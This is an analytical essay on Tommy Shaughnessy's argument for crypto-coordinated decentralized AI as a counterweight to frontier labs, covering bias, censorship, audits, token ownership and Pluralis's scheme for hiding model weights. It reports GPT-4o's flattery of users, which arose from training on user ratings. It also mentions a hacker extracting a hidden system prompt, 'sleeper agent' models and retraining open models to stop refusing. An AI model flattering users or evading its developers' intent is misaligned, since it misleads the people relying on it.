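# Tommy Shaughnessy's case for decentralized AI against centralized frontier labs

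## Who Tommy Shaughnessy is and what the argument says

Tommy Shaughnessy is a crypto investor and podcast host who argues that the world needs AI that the public builds and owns through crypto networks. Most people get their AI from frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Shaughnessy thinks this gives too much power to too few companies, and he wants an alternative to exist alongside them. A reader can share his political worry about these companies without accepting his claim about what crypto can do.

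### Shaughnessy and Delphi

Delphi Digital began in 2018 as a research firm that sold crypto reports to funds and other investors. It has since grown into three companies. One does research, Delphi Labs builds and incubates projects, and Delphi Ventures invests. Anil Lulla, another co-founder, told the AI podcast Limitless in July 2025 that the three companies had about 88 staff in total. Delphi Ventures has invested since 2019 and uses only its own capital, so any gains or losses are Delphi's own.

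Blockworks, a crypto media company, lists Shaughnessy as co-founder of Delphi Digital and founding partner of Delphi Ventures. Yan Liberman runs the fund as managing partner. Shaughnessy hosts the firm's main podcast, and Lulla credits Shaughnessy with getting into AI early, while most of the firm was still focused on crypto.

Shaughnessy's role seems not to have changed in 2026. In a summer 2026 episode of The Delphi Podcast, *OpenAI is Making a MASSIVE Mistake*, the host introduces himself as "Tommy from Delphi Ventures" and says "we" when discussing the fund's investments. Lulla, Liberman and José Macedo gave the Limitless interview without Shaughnessy, but other partners often speak for Delphi on AI, so his absence is no reason to suspect he has left.

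### Four things that can be decentralized

An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. OpenAI does not publish the weights of its main models, so outsiders can use those models only through an online service. Such models are called closed. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Shaughnessy, like many people, usually calls these models "open source", though strictly that term means more than published weights. A developer can publish the weights but withhold the training data and code, which prevents outsiders from retracing how the model was made.

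Crypto lets strangers keep accounts with each other. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain together, and a token is a tradable unit on that ledger. A network can pay tokens to people who contribute computing power, data or money, and sometimes the tokens also give their holders votes or a claim on revenue. Decentralized AI is AI that many independent parties train, run, own or govern together, usually with a crypto network to coordinate the work.

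The "or" in that definition means that a project can qualify by decentralizing only one of the four.

Decentralized training runs on machines owned by independent parties who need not trust one another. It differs from distributed training, in which a company can train one model across several of its own data centers and keep full control. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* presents a decentralized network in which people train a model cooperatively and the Solana blockchain coordinates the work. Bittensor, another crypto network, organizes the work as contests. According to Macrocosmos, a company that runs several of these contests, "miners" supply computing power and skill, and "validators" rank what the miners produce and reward them accordingly. In the contest for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, the winner receives the whole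 reward.

Inference is the use of a trained model to answer users' requests. Ambient, a startup in which Delphi has invested, sends each request to whichever independent operator has spare GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. But one of the models it serves is Kimi, which the Chinese company Moonshot trained in the ordinary centralized way, so only its inference is decentralized.

Tokens can spread ownership and profits widely without spreading governance, which means deciding what a model is for, what it refuses and what counts as good work. On Bittensor, for instance, each contest has an owner who defines both the task and the scoring, however many machines take part.

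### Where Shaughnessy makes the case

The fullest statement of the argument is Delphi Digital's *Crypto x AI Is Inevitable*, an essay on the firm's members' site. That copy has no byline or date, but Shaughnessy almost certainly wrote it. Coinlive, a crypto news site, published a translated version under the name "Tommy", with Shaughnessy's X account as the source. The writer also ends by asking founders to message "me or anyone at Delphi Ventures".

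Judging by its references to recent events, the essay first went up on X around the end of January 2024. Shaughnessy writes that Nous Research had announced a new Bittensor project "just this week" ("just today" in the translated version), and ChainCatcher's *The open-source AI research organization Nous Research announced the establishment* (2024) reported the announcement on 30 January. He also refers readers to a recent podcast with the crypto startup Upshot. Delphi Ventures' *Nick Emmons* (2024), the episode with Upshot's chief executive, came out on 15 January.

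Shaughnessy returned to the subject in threads on X on 9 May and 31 October 2024, and in podcasts on 25 June 2024, on 21 July 2025 and in the summer of 2026. He hosts the podcasts and mostly asks the questions, so many of the boldest statements come from guests. Travis Good, Ambient's co-founder, predicted in the 2026 episode that "open source is going to win". In The Delphi Podcast's *José Macedo and Pondering Durian*, from July 2025, Macedo said he had "always been skeptical on open source".

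### The argument in five premises

Shaughnessy never sets the argument out in steps. Put in order, the essay comes to this:

1. AI will sit beneath most of life. Shaughnessy expects it to "permeate every facet of your life, even without your awareness", and borrows an illustration from the book *AI 2041*, in which a family's insurance app ends up restricting whom the daughter may love.
2. If a few closed labs supply that AI, their biases and limits reach everyone. Good intentions do not help, in Shaughnessy's view, because any group of people has some bias. What makes the bias dangerous is dependence. Customers had already built some 3 million custom versions of ChatGPT, and a slight adjustment to the model underneath would pass into all of them.
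3. Open, auditable, community-owned AI avoids this. Auditability means that outsiders can check how a developer trained a model, and whether the promised model really answered a request. Shaughnessy concedes that most people could not do the checking and expects them to hire a person, or an AI, who can.
4. Crypto can fund and coordinate such AI. People would put in cash, data or time on their own hardware, down to the graphics chips in their Macs, and would own part of the resulting model.
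5. AI made this way can become good enough to be a real alternative.

The conclusion is that decentralized AI is a needed counterweight to the frontier labs.

The fifth premise gets the least support. Shaughnessy acknowledges two obstacles. Tokens attract hardware owners and speculators, but OpenAI already has the customers. Crypto's middling reputation also puts off the AI researchers these projects would need to recruit. Shaughnessy's only answer on recruitment is that learning crypto is easier than learning to build a foundational model, which is probably true but doesn't give researchers a reason to switch. The essay doesn't estimate the cost of training a leading model on a decentralized network, which was the first thing a reader asked about in the comments.

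There is also a gap between the second premise and the third. If every group of people has some bias, so does a community of token holders, and community ownership cannot remove bias. At most, it can make bias easier to spot, because outsiders can inspect the model, and easier to escape, because people who dislike the model can copy and change it. This claim is easier to defend than the stronger one the essay's language suggests.

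But inspecting and copying depend on openness, and openness does not obviously need crypto. By July 2025 Shaughnessy credited China with the best open models and described the situation as "freedom from China and centralization from the US". Ordinary companies made those models without crypto tokens. Anyone who argues that the need for open AI implies a need for crypto has to show what a decentralized network adds that a company publishing its weights does not.

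### Inevitability and war

The essay's title declares the union of crypto and AI inevitable. A few paragraphs in, Shaughnessy writes that "Centralized AI is an inevitability" too, and then: "We need an alternative." Read together, the lines predict a world that contains both. (They also sit a little awkwardly with each other, since nobody needs to campaign for something that is going to happen anyway.)

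In one passage, Shaughnessy goes further and seems to suggest that crypto networks could replace the labs. He writes that while the labs deal with lawsuits and moral worries about releasing ever smarter systems, crypto networks can launch "without the bureaucracy and simply win". He also counts freedom from ethical hesitation as an advantage, though elsewhere in the essay he calls crowdfunded open models "the safest path forward".

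Shaughnessy's later remarks fit the milder reading better. In the 2026 episode, the best outcome Shaughnessy describes is that the labs' frontier models discover new materials while open models give everyone else intelligence as cheaply as possible. Shaughnessy also worries that businesses will leave the labs too fast, and that the lost revenue will hurt the chances of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). Someone who wanted the labs gone would be unlikely to worry about that. The 2024 essay dwells on hidden bias, whereas by 2026 Shaughnessy talks more about cost and about not getting "nerfed by an AI lab", meaning that a lab deliberately weakens what a customer can use.

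Shaughnessy framed the argument most combatively in mid-2024, when he and Rinko hosted a discussion of nearly two hours titled *The War Between Centralized (OpenAI, Gemini, Anthropic) and Crypto x AI's Open Source Movement* (Shaughnessy and Rinko, 2024). On X, he set the community against "a centralized black box". The panel included no one from a frontier lab, though it discussed some difficulties for its own side, including consumers' taste for convenience and large companies' head start in reaching users. The two-camp framing doesn't fit the Chinese developers whom Shaughnessy praises, because they are centralized companies that publish their weights.

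### The financial interest

Shaughnessy stands to gain if people believe the argument. In the July 2025 podcast, Shaughnessy said Delphi had invested more than $25 million over three years where crypto and AI meet. The essay ends with a list of eleven holdings, four of which (io.net, Inference Labs, TestMachine and Upshot) it cites earlier as leaders or good examples. A fifth, Taofu, sells a token tied to Bittensor, a network Shaughnessy mentions repeatedly. After the list, the essay invites founders to get in touch, so it also serves as an advertisement for the fund.

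Shaughnessy published the list, attached a token disclosure to the thread of 31 October 2024, and told listeners at the start of the 2026 episode that Delphi had invested in the guest's company. The essay also favorably mentions Akash, Gensyn, Giza and Modulus Labs, which are not on the list.

Two months before Shaughnessy's essay, Breitman (2023) warned in *Beware of crypto grifters looking to crash the AI party* that "crypto hustlers" were attaching themselves to AI after a run of scandals. Kathleen Breitman co-founded the blockchain Tezos, so she was criticizing her own industry. Her warning was about the industry in general and is not evidence against Shaughnessy.

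An investor who sincerely held these views would buy exactly these assets, so the holdings don't show whether the belief or the money came first. They don't make any premise false either, but they are a reason to look for independent evidence, more so for some premises than for others. Many people with no stake in crypto think that AI will be everywhere and that a few companies will have great influence over it, and neither premise by itself raises the price of a token. The value of Delphi's portfolio depends on the claims that crypto is the right way to pay for open AI and that the result can compete. Shaughnessy's confidence in those claims should count for little without independent support.

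Delphi's own analysts have had doubts about the first of those points. Delphi Digital's *Crypto Native AI Infrastructure for Scaling Real World Systems* opens with an internal meeting where the research team wondered how many AI applications require crypto. It acknowledges that the leading ones "function well enough without blockchain-based systems".

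## Power, bias and censorship in closed labs

Most companies that sell AI products rent a model from a lab instead of training their own. Shaughnessy's case against the labs starts from this dependence.

### One model under many products

A custom ChatGPT is OpenAI's model plus instructions, and perhaps files, that its builder has added. The model runs on OpenAI's computers, so if OpenAI replaces it, the custom version behaves differently even though its builder has changed nothing and may not know.

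In the Delphi Digital essay, Shaughnessy asks whether readers are comfortable with a slight adjustment that "ripples through society." Shared software has always carried a similar risk, but a bad update often breaks something people notice. A model that has become a little harsher or more agreeable still works, so people keep relying on it.

The essay gives the example of an AI jury that doubles a defendant's prison term because of skin color or the unusual spelling of a name. Human jurors have prejudices too, but jurors change from trial to trial. If every court used the same model, every defendant would face the same prejudice.

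Shaughnessy traces such bias to OpenAI's board, without accusing it of bad faith. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, makes a similar point about the well-meaning people who run the labs: "good intentions are not a governance system". (Andy Konwinski co-founded the software company Databricks.)

However, a board influences a model's answers only indirectly. Board members hire people and approve policies, engineers turn those policies into training data and scoring rules, and the model also picks up biases from large amounts of text that no board member chose. The board's opinions may be a fairly small part of the danger. A bigger part may be that a model's owner can change it without understanding what the change will do, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025.

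### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

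The problem came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, "reward signals" score them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked good on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

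OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, but none measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". OpenAI didn't announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

Shaughnessy is right about the reach of closed labs. Within two days, a vast number of people had a chatbot with a different personality, and nobody had told them. OpenAI later wrote of "so many people depending on a single system for guidance".

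However, businesses that build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface did not necessarily get the flattering model. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, describes that model as a custom GPT-4o that ChatGPT used. Businesses using the programming interface can usually pick a dated version, which stays the same until OpenAI retires it. A change to ChatGPT's model is most likely to affect custom ChatGPTs, Shaughnessy's own example, because they run inside ChatGPT.

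The case fits the argument about the board less well, because OpenAI did not want this behavior and its published guidelines discourage it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The behavior also came partly from users' own ratings. That is a problem for the hope that a community will steer AI better than a company does, because a network that trained its model on members' votes could easily end up with the same flattery.

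By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted around five days. Central control had let OpenAI spread the fault, but it also let the company remove it. Paul Roetzer, who runs the Marketing AI Institute, contrasted this with open models: "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back."

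Roetzer is right that a developer cannot recall weights people have already downloaded, but it also can't force them to install new ones. People running an open model on their own machines would have got the flattering version only if they installed it, and they could have gone back to the old one the same day. A bad open model probably spreads more slowly than a bad closed one and stays in use longer.

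Users complained within days, partly because flattery is easy to spot. A jury model that added a few months to some people's sentences would be much harder to catch, because each defendant sees only one case.

Even in the case of the flattery, outsiders had little information until OpenAI explained what had happened. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its hidden system prompt, then compared it with the one used after the withdrawal. Relying on hackers is a poor way to audit a product with half a billion users. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle changes, hold back launches over behavior problems, and let users choose among several default personalities. These reforms are sensible, but OpenAI can also reverse them.

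### How concentrated the labs are

OpenAI and Anthropic together received over 60% of the venture capital committed to US startups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. The total was $412.7 billion (Axios, 2026), so the two labs raised roughly $250 billion in six months. One OpenAI round brought in $122 billion (PitchBook, 2026). AI companies as a whole raised $355.9 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *US venture funding hits $412.7B in first half as AI deals dominate* (2026), so the two labs received about 70% of the venture capital that went to AI.

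These numbers measure what investors are betting on, not who controls the AI that people use. They leave out Google, which can pay for its models from its own revenue. They do show how hard it would be for a newcomer to catch up. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions and says universities are essentially shut out.

On the Bankless podcast's *AI ROLLUP #13* (2025), Shaughnessy said he didn't want to live in a world where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, controls "a single model that dictates our lives". OpenAI has no such monopoly in 2026. It competes with Anthropic and Google, and all three compete with Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, a powerful and cheaper open-weight model, the chipmaker Nvidia signed a public letter supporting open-weight models, along with Microsoft, Meta and the investment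 firm Andreessen Horowitz. Axios pointed out that most of the signatories probably expect open models to bring them business.

The same Axios columnist had suggested in early 2025 that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, might be an "extinction-level event" for investors who had invested heavily in the frontier labs. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have released much stronger models, and their revenues have grown enormously. Open rivals compete with the labs but have not displaced them so far.

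The second premise can survive this objection because it requires only a few dominant labs, not a monopoly. Four companies could still pass similar biases to most of the world if their models learned from similar text and their lawyers feared similar lawsuits. Competition mainly helps customers who notice a problem and can switch, and Shaughnessy complained to a guest in The Delphi Podcast's *Sam Lehman* episode that swapping models is "really not that easy". Competition does little for the defendant before the AI jury, since the court is the customer. A decentralized alternative would help that defendant only if the court chose to use it.

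People who propose quite different remedies share the worry. A 2024 essay published by Chatham House, the British think tank, calls concentrated power a fundamental risk of AI. It recommends open models, public investment, and that governments treat decentralizing AI as a goal in its own right, much like antitrust policy. Konwinski wants a large research commons funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. Mike McCormick, who runs Halcyon, a nonprofit and investment fund concerned with AI safety, said on The Delphi Podcast's *Mike McCormick* in October 2025 that society should probably aim for a stable balance among several developers, perhaps five or ten, with roughly equal models. None of these proposals needs a token, and they make the second premise more credible because it doesn't depend on the word of crypto investors.

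### Three kinds of censorship

Shaughnessy also objects to the labs on grounds of freedom, drawing on values from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum. Cypherpunks are activists who promote cryptography as a protection for individual liberty, and Buterin (2023) listed the cypherpunk values that he thought Ethereum should return to. Shaughnessy writes that all of these values apply to AI, and names open participation from anywhere in the world, censorship resistance, neutrality, cooperation and "no deplatforming".

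Buterin defines censorship resistance to mean that no central actor should be able to interfere with a particular user or application. That is a reasonable requirement for a blockchain, which can process a payment regardless of its purpose. It is harder to apply to a language model, because a model has to respond to a question somehow, even if only by declining, and its training shapes the response. Even if a network of computers were neutral about which models it runs, the models themselves couldn't be neutral in the same sense.

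People who complain of censorship in AI sometimes mean that a model refuses to produce an output. Shaughnessy says the labs keep "kneecapping models due to moral and ethical concerns". When Erik Voorhees, who founded the crypto exchange ShapeShift, launched an AI app called Venice in 2024, he criticized the "weird, creepy, paternalistic censorship" of the leading apps and asked whether people were really talking to a "multi-billion dollar bias simulator" (Axios, 2024). Venice was built on an open model from Nous and does not censor its answers.

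Open weights make an app like that possible, since anyone who has them can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Spreading the work over independent computers doesn't reduce refusals, because the same model will refuse the same requests no matter who runs it.

A provider may also refuse a user, for instance by closing an account or excluding a country, and it can do so quietly. In mid-2026 Anthropic drew criticism for a policy that let its product silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed it had the right to make that decision.

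A decentralized network has the most to offer here. If the operators are independent and no one controls which of them gets a request, a user whom one operator turns away can go to another. Venice also claims that the computers answering a request don't receive the sender's identity, so their operators can't single anyone out. Someone with good enough hardware can get the same result by downloading an open-weight model and running it at home. The app through which users reach a network can also turn them away. Buterin warns that people can build crypto systems that ignore these values, such as a supposedly decentralized system that a few key holders control.

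The remaining case is a government banning a model, which Voorhees raised with Shaughnessy (2024) in *Erik Voorhees*, the 14 October interview that opened Delphi's month of online events on crypto and AI. Voorhees thinks that "one of the biggest dangers to humanity" is that people will let themselves be convinced that open-source AI is too dangerous, and that governments will then outlaw or heavily restrict it. This is the view of Voorhees, whom Shaughnessy was interviewing. Delphi described the episode in milder terms, citing the "potential risks" of centralized models and the importance of offering an alternative.

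Decentralization would make such a ban harder to enforce, because copies of the model would sit on machines in many countries and governments would have no single company to order to stop. The model would still be illegal, so a hospital or a bank would presumably obey the ban, and a government could still go after app stores, token exchanges and the owners of large numbers of GPUs. Whether a model that no government can stop is desirable depends on what it can do.

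### Open models from China

Shaughnessy told McCormick in the October 2025 episode that it was "just so weird" to get open models from China and closed ones from the US, as if there were "freedom there, but not here". McCormick replied that the Chinese models will not criticize the Chinese Communist Party, and hesitated to call them "totally open and free". McCormick also saw a strategic explanation. A developer that is behind in the race has a reason to give its model away, because other people will then build on it, and Meta had arguably been doing the same.

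Shaughnessy was talking about the freedom to download a model and change it, while McCormick was talking about the range of answers a model will give. A Chinese open-weight model can leave users largely free to modify it but give a narrower range of answers. A closed American model may generate criticism of any government, but its owner still has full control over it.

McCormick's example also shows how state censorship can end up inside a model that no state has banned. Running such a model on a crypto network doesn't remove the censorship, because operators on Ambient's network who serve Kimi also serve whatever limits Moonshot trained into it. Moonshot publishes the weights, so outsiders can try to train the limits away, which is a real advantage over a closed model, whose users can only complain or leave. But outsiders have to identify the limits first, and a slight slant in a model's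 account of Taiwan's history is much harder to notice than a refusal to discuss the Party.

### Checking the training and checking the request

Shaughnessy wants auditability to provide two assurances, "we built this model how you said" and "my request wasn't messed with", which require quite different audits.

Buterin's standard for auditability is that anyone should be able to verify that an application follows the rules its developers claim, for example by running a full node, a computer that independently checks a blockchain's transactions. Repeating a frontier model's training to check it would be extremely expensive, so an auditor would have to work from records, including the training data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. Published weights are only the end product, so they can't replace those records.

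In TWIML AI's *The Decentralized Future of Private AI with Illia Polosukhin*, Illia Polosukhin argues for open training as a way to eliminate hidden biases and "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger sets off different behavior. Polosukhin co-invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and later co-founded Near AI.

Checking a request is easier. Whoever runs the model could secretly swap in a cheaper one or add instructions to the question. Shaughnessy asks how anyone can be sure that entrants in Bittensor's text-generation contest aren't passing prompts to ChatGPT or to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. "I don't know the answer", he admits. The problem is worse on a decentralized network than with a well-known company, because the user has no idea who is running the model.

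One solution is a zero-knowledge proof. The operator first publishes a fingerprint of the model, a short code computed from its weights that would change if anyone altered them. With each answer, the operator then sends a mathematical proof that those weights produced that answer to that question. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Shaughnessy imagines the crypto exchange Uniswap taking guidance from a big model that runs elsewhere, with a proof that nobody has tampered with the model. However, making the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, which is a serious problem for large models.

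Secure hardware is cheaper. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a chip, designed to keep out even the machine's owner. The chip signs a statement of which program it has loaded, and the user's software checks the signature before sending anything. The user still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody has found a way in. Voorhees, whose company, Venice, is marketed on privacy, has discussed on an Unchained podcast why "provable privacy" is a Sisyphean technical challenge.

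Neither method requires a decentralized network. Both can keep the weights secret while showing that the operator used them, and Near AI uses enclaves partly to protect companies' proprietary models. A closed lab could offer the same assurance, so Shaughnessy goes too far in writing that centralized AI "just can't offer" transparency about requests. It would be fairer to say that a network of strangers needs the proof more than a lab that can rely on its reputation.

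Such a check might have exposed Anthropic's degraded answers if it had covered everything between the question and the reply, including any hidden instructions. In the GPT-4o case, users would have learned from a new fingerprint on the first day that OpenAI had changed the model, but not that the new model was sycophantic.

Reading the weights would not show whether the AI jury is prejudiced against foreign names either, because they are billions of unlabeled numbers. An auditor has to give the jury the same case many times, changing only the name, and compare the sentences. Auditors can test a closed model this way too, but its owner can limit the number of questions or change the model halfway through. With public weights, the auditor has a fixed copy and can run as many trials as the hardware allows. Researchers can also look inside the model for the clusters of artificial neurons that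 lead to a particular answer, as Goodfire, a company that McCormick's fund has backed, does.

All this makes bias easier to find, as Chatham House argues, but only if someone thinks to look for it. Shaughnessy promises models that "anyone can audit in real time for biases or issues". OpenAI had GPT-4o's weights, training data and reward signals, as well as expert testers, but it missed the model's flattery because it had no test for it.

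## Community ownership and open access

People who have no say over a model can do little about a bias they find in it. Shaughnessy proposes making them part-owners in return for the computing power, money or data they contribute. In the Delphi Digital essay, Shaughnessy also imagines a network that pays people for their data, with their consent, whereas OpenAI ended up in a lawsuit with the New York Times.

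Shaughnessy never spells out what a part-owner would get, and there are at least four possibilities.

### What owning a model can mean

Owning a model could mean holding its weights, which would let the owner run and change it without asking anyone. It could instead mean having a share of the revenue, a vote on the model's direction, or a right to use it.

A person can have a model's weights, a vote in the company that makes it, a share of its income or a right to use it without having all four. Anyone who downloads Kimi has the weights, but no vote at Moonshot and no share of its income. An investor in OpenAI may profit from its models without seeing their weights. A ChatGPT subscriber has a right to use the model for as long as OpenAI offers it.

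Tokens suit revenue, votes and usage rights fairly well, because a network can divide these into tiny fractions. It can't usefully divide a model's weights, because a small fraction of them does nothing on its own, while a full copy works as well as the original.

### A worked example

Suppose a network uses $50 million worth of computing power to train a model, then issues tokens that give holders votes and a share of the profits. It gives 60% of the tokens to the people who supplied the computing power and 40% to its founders and investors. Someone who supplied $50,000 worth of computing power, or 0.1% of the total, gets 0.1% of that 60%, which is 0.06% of all tokens.

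If the network pays out $10 million a year, this person receives $6,000. The computing power was worth about $50,000, so earning that back would take more than eight years, and few models stay competitive for that long. The person could sell the tokens sooner, but only at whatever price buyers will pay.

The person also has 0.06% of the votes, which is negligible alone. Together the contributors have 60% and can outvote the founders and investors if enough contributors vote. If only half of the contributors' tokens are voted, they lose 30% to 40%.

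If five investors bought tokens until they held 55% between them, a contributor who didn't sell would still own 0.06% and receive $6,000, but the other holders could no longer win any vote that the five opposed. The five could change what the model refuses, raise its price, or cut the payments to everyone else if the network's rules allow it. Shaughnessy objects to a small board steering OpenAI's models, but this network would in effect have one too.

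### Who holds the tokens on Bittensor

Ownership of Bittensor seems to be concentrated among a few large holders. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analyzed nearly two years of daily records from all 64 of the network's contests, called subnets. It examined stake, the tokens that participants lock up in the network, because validators with more stake have more influence over who gets paid. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

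Stake also predicted income better than work quality did. For miners, the correlation between stake and reward was mostly between 0.5 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between reward and validators' scores for the miners' work was only 0.1 to 0.3.

Wallet data can misstate how concentrated ownership is, though. One person can own several wallets, which would hide some of the concentration, and a validator's stake may include tokens entrusted to it by many smaller holders, which would exaggerate it. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66%. Larger and older subnets were also less concentrated. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, so they are not entirely neutral about Bittensor.

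Their data stop on 12 February 2025, the day before a major upgrade. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide new tokens among the subnets. Because their votes depended on stake, a much smaller group was in charge in practice, according to FalconX's *State of Bittensor*. The upgrade gave each subnet its own token and at first based the subnet's share on that token's price. Anyone can now influence the division by buying tokens, though people with more money still have more influence.

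The payments also differ from those in the invented example. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) describes how Bittensor mints new tokens and gives 41% of each subnet's allotment to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner. It compares this income to seigniorage, the profit a government makes by issuing money. A miner can therefore earn tokens from a subnet that has no paying customers. The tokens keep their value only while other people want to buy them, whereas a share of revenue depends on people wanting to use the model.

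### Open weights against paid ownership

If the network in the example publishes its weights, another company can download the model, run it in an efficient data center and charge less, because it doesn't have to recover the $50 million. Customers leave for the cheaper service, and the contributor loses the $6,000. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, conclude that contributors cannot earn their money back from a model that every participant is free to take.

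That may be a little too strong, since companies make money from free software by selling services around it. But the money goes to whoever runs the model well, and that may not be whoever trained it. For example, Ambient's operators can earn fees for running Kimi, which Moonshot trained.

Shaughnessy wants the models to be open source, and he also wants the people who pay for them to own a valuable share. He doesn't mention in the essay that these goals conflict. The network could keep the weights private and charge for access, but its model would then be closed, like OpenAI's, only with more owners.

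### Pluralis and the model nobody holds

Pluralis Research, a startup founded by Alexander Long, is trying to get around this conflict. By March 2025, it had raised $7.6 million in investment led by the venture firms CoinFund and Union Square Ventures (Weiss, 2025). In *A Third Path*, Long (2025) proposes making the code and training data public and letting anyone join the training, but never letting any participant hold the full set of weights.

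*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes credentials that a network would give participants in proportion to the computing power they supply. Holders could use the model or sell their credentials to someone who wants to use it. They would also share in its governance, although Long accepts that bigger suppliers will have more influence. USV, one of the investors, calls such models "protocol-owned" and says the revenue from their use will go back to the contributors.

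A language model processes text in layers, one after another. Pluralis groups these layers into stages and gives each participant's machine only one stage. Each machine does its part of the calculation and sends the result to a machine at the next stage.

A patient thief could still collect the whole model by leaving and rejoining under new names until they had been assigned every stage. To prevent this, the network keeps changing the weights in ways that cancel out. Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 5, so that together they multiply by 30. The network multiplies the first weight by a random number, say 2, and divides the second by the same number. The weights are now 12 and 2.5, which still multiply to 30. Some rounds later they might be 60 and 0.5, with the same product. But a thief who copied the 12 early on and the 0.5 later would have a model that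 multiplies by 6 instead of 30.

Real models use large grids of numbers, called matrices. If V is the last matrix of one stage and U the first matrix of the next, the network picks a random invertible matrix T and replaces them with VT and T⁻¹U. The product is still VU, so the model behaves as before. Participants know the latest change, so they can match pieces that are one round apart. To match pieces from rounds further apart, they would have to guess a matrix with millions of entries.

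This means that a thief must collect every stage within three consecutive rounds. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of that at roughly (T − 2)(3pR)^S, where T is now the number of rounds, p is the thief's share of the machines, R is the number of copies of each stage and S is the number of stages. If a model has 30 stages and ten copies of each, a thief with 1% of the machines would almost certainly collect the whole model within 100 rounds if the weights didn't change. Changing the weights reduces the chance to about one in 50 trillion.

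However, the protection weakens quickly as the thief controls more machines. At 10% of the machines, the approximation no longer works, and theft is almost certain according to the fuller formula behind it. Pluralis could reduce the risk by keeping each participant at a single stage, but it would have to recognize people who come back under a new name.

A thief could also take mismatched pieces and train them until they fit together. In tests on a model with about a billion weights, this took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train the model from scratch, so it would hardly be worthwhile. The tests were simulations on a single machine, so they don't show how well the defense would work against real attackers on the internet.

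Long calls the hidden weights a "single compromise" and thinks the approach still allows stronger audits than publishing finished weights, because everyone can see the code and data. This is probably true for audits of how a model was trained. But auditors can't get a fixed copy to test, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights.

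People can't escape a biased Pluralis model by copying and changing it. Members who lose a vote can sell their credentials and leave, much as unhappy shareholders can, but they can't take the model with them, which seriously weakens Shaughnessy's argument.

Pluralis has so far kept a large role. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a training run with 330 machines from outside contributors and say it "was not decentralized". Pluralis ran the first and last stages, decided which machines could join and saved copies of the stages during training, so it could apparently have assembled the whole model. In another run in September 2026, machines passed work directly to one another instead of through central coordinators, according to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*. Pluralis still says that models should be "owned by the collective".

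### Lock-in and restricted access

Most people will never own part of a model, and for them access matters more. In the 2025 episode of The Delphi Podcast with Sam Lehman, an investor at the crypto fund Symbolic Capital, Shaughnessy called lock-in "a real issue", especially because of memory. ChatGPT can remember what a user has told it, while a rival service starts without that information. Lehman had been a devoted user of Claude, Anthropic's model, but now felt "pretty locked in" to OpenAI.

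Shaughnessy had run into another form of lock-in while building an AI agent named Bob to work as an analyst. Instructions and settings that suit one model don't give the same results with another, so anyone who switches models has to adjust them again.

Decentralized ownership does little about either problem. Instructions written for one open model also need reworking for another, and a crypto network could hold on to users' memories just as a company can. A rule that lets people export their data would help with memory regardless of who owns the model. Open weights do offer one protection, because a business that has downloaded its model can keep it for as long as it likes. A Pluralis model wouldn't offer this, because it works only while enough participants keep their machines running.

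Labs also decide who may use their models in full. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. This is a milder restriction than withholding the model entirely, but whatever its safety reasons, Anthropic still chooses who qualifies for Mythos.

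Some people object to anyone having that choice. Catalini, in *Intelligence wants to be free*, argues that deciding who may use frontier AI is "simply too much power for any single company or administration". (Catalini worked on Libra, Facebook's abandoned digital currency.)

If a community-owned network withheld its weights, its token holders would also have to vote on who may use the model. Long expects such a community to set standards for responsible use, and a majority could decide to exclude some users or charge more than they can pay. Once a company or a network publishes its weights, it can no longer choose who uses the model.

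### Whether ownership needs a token

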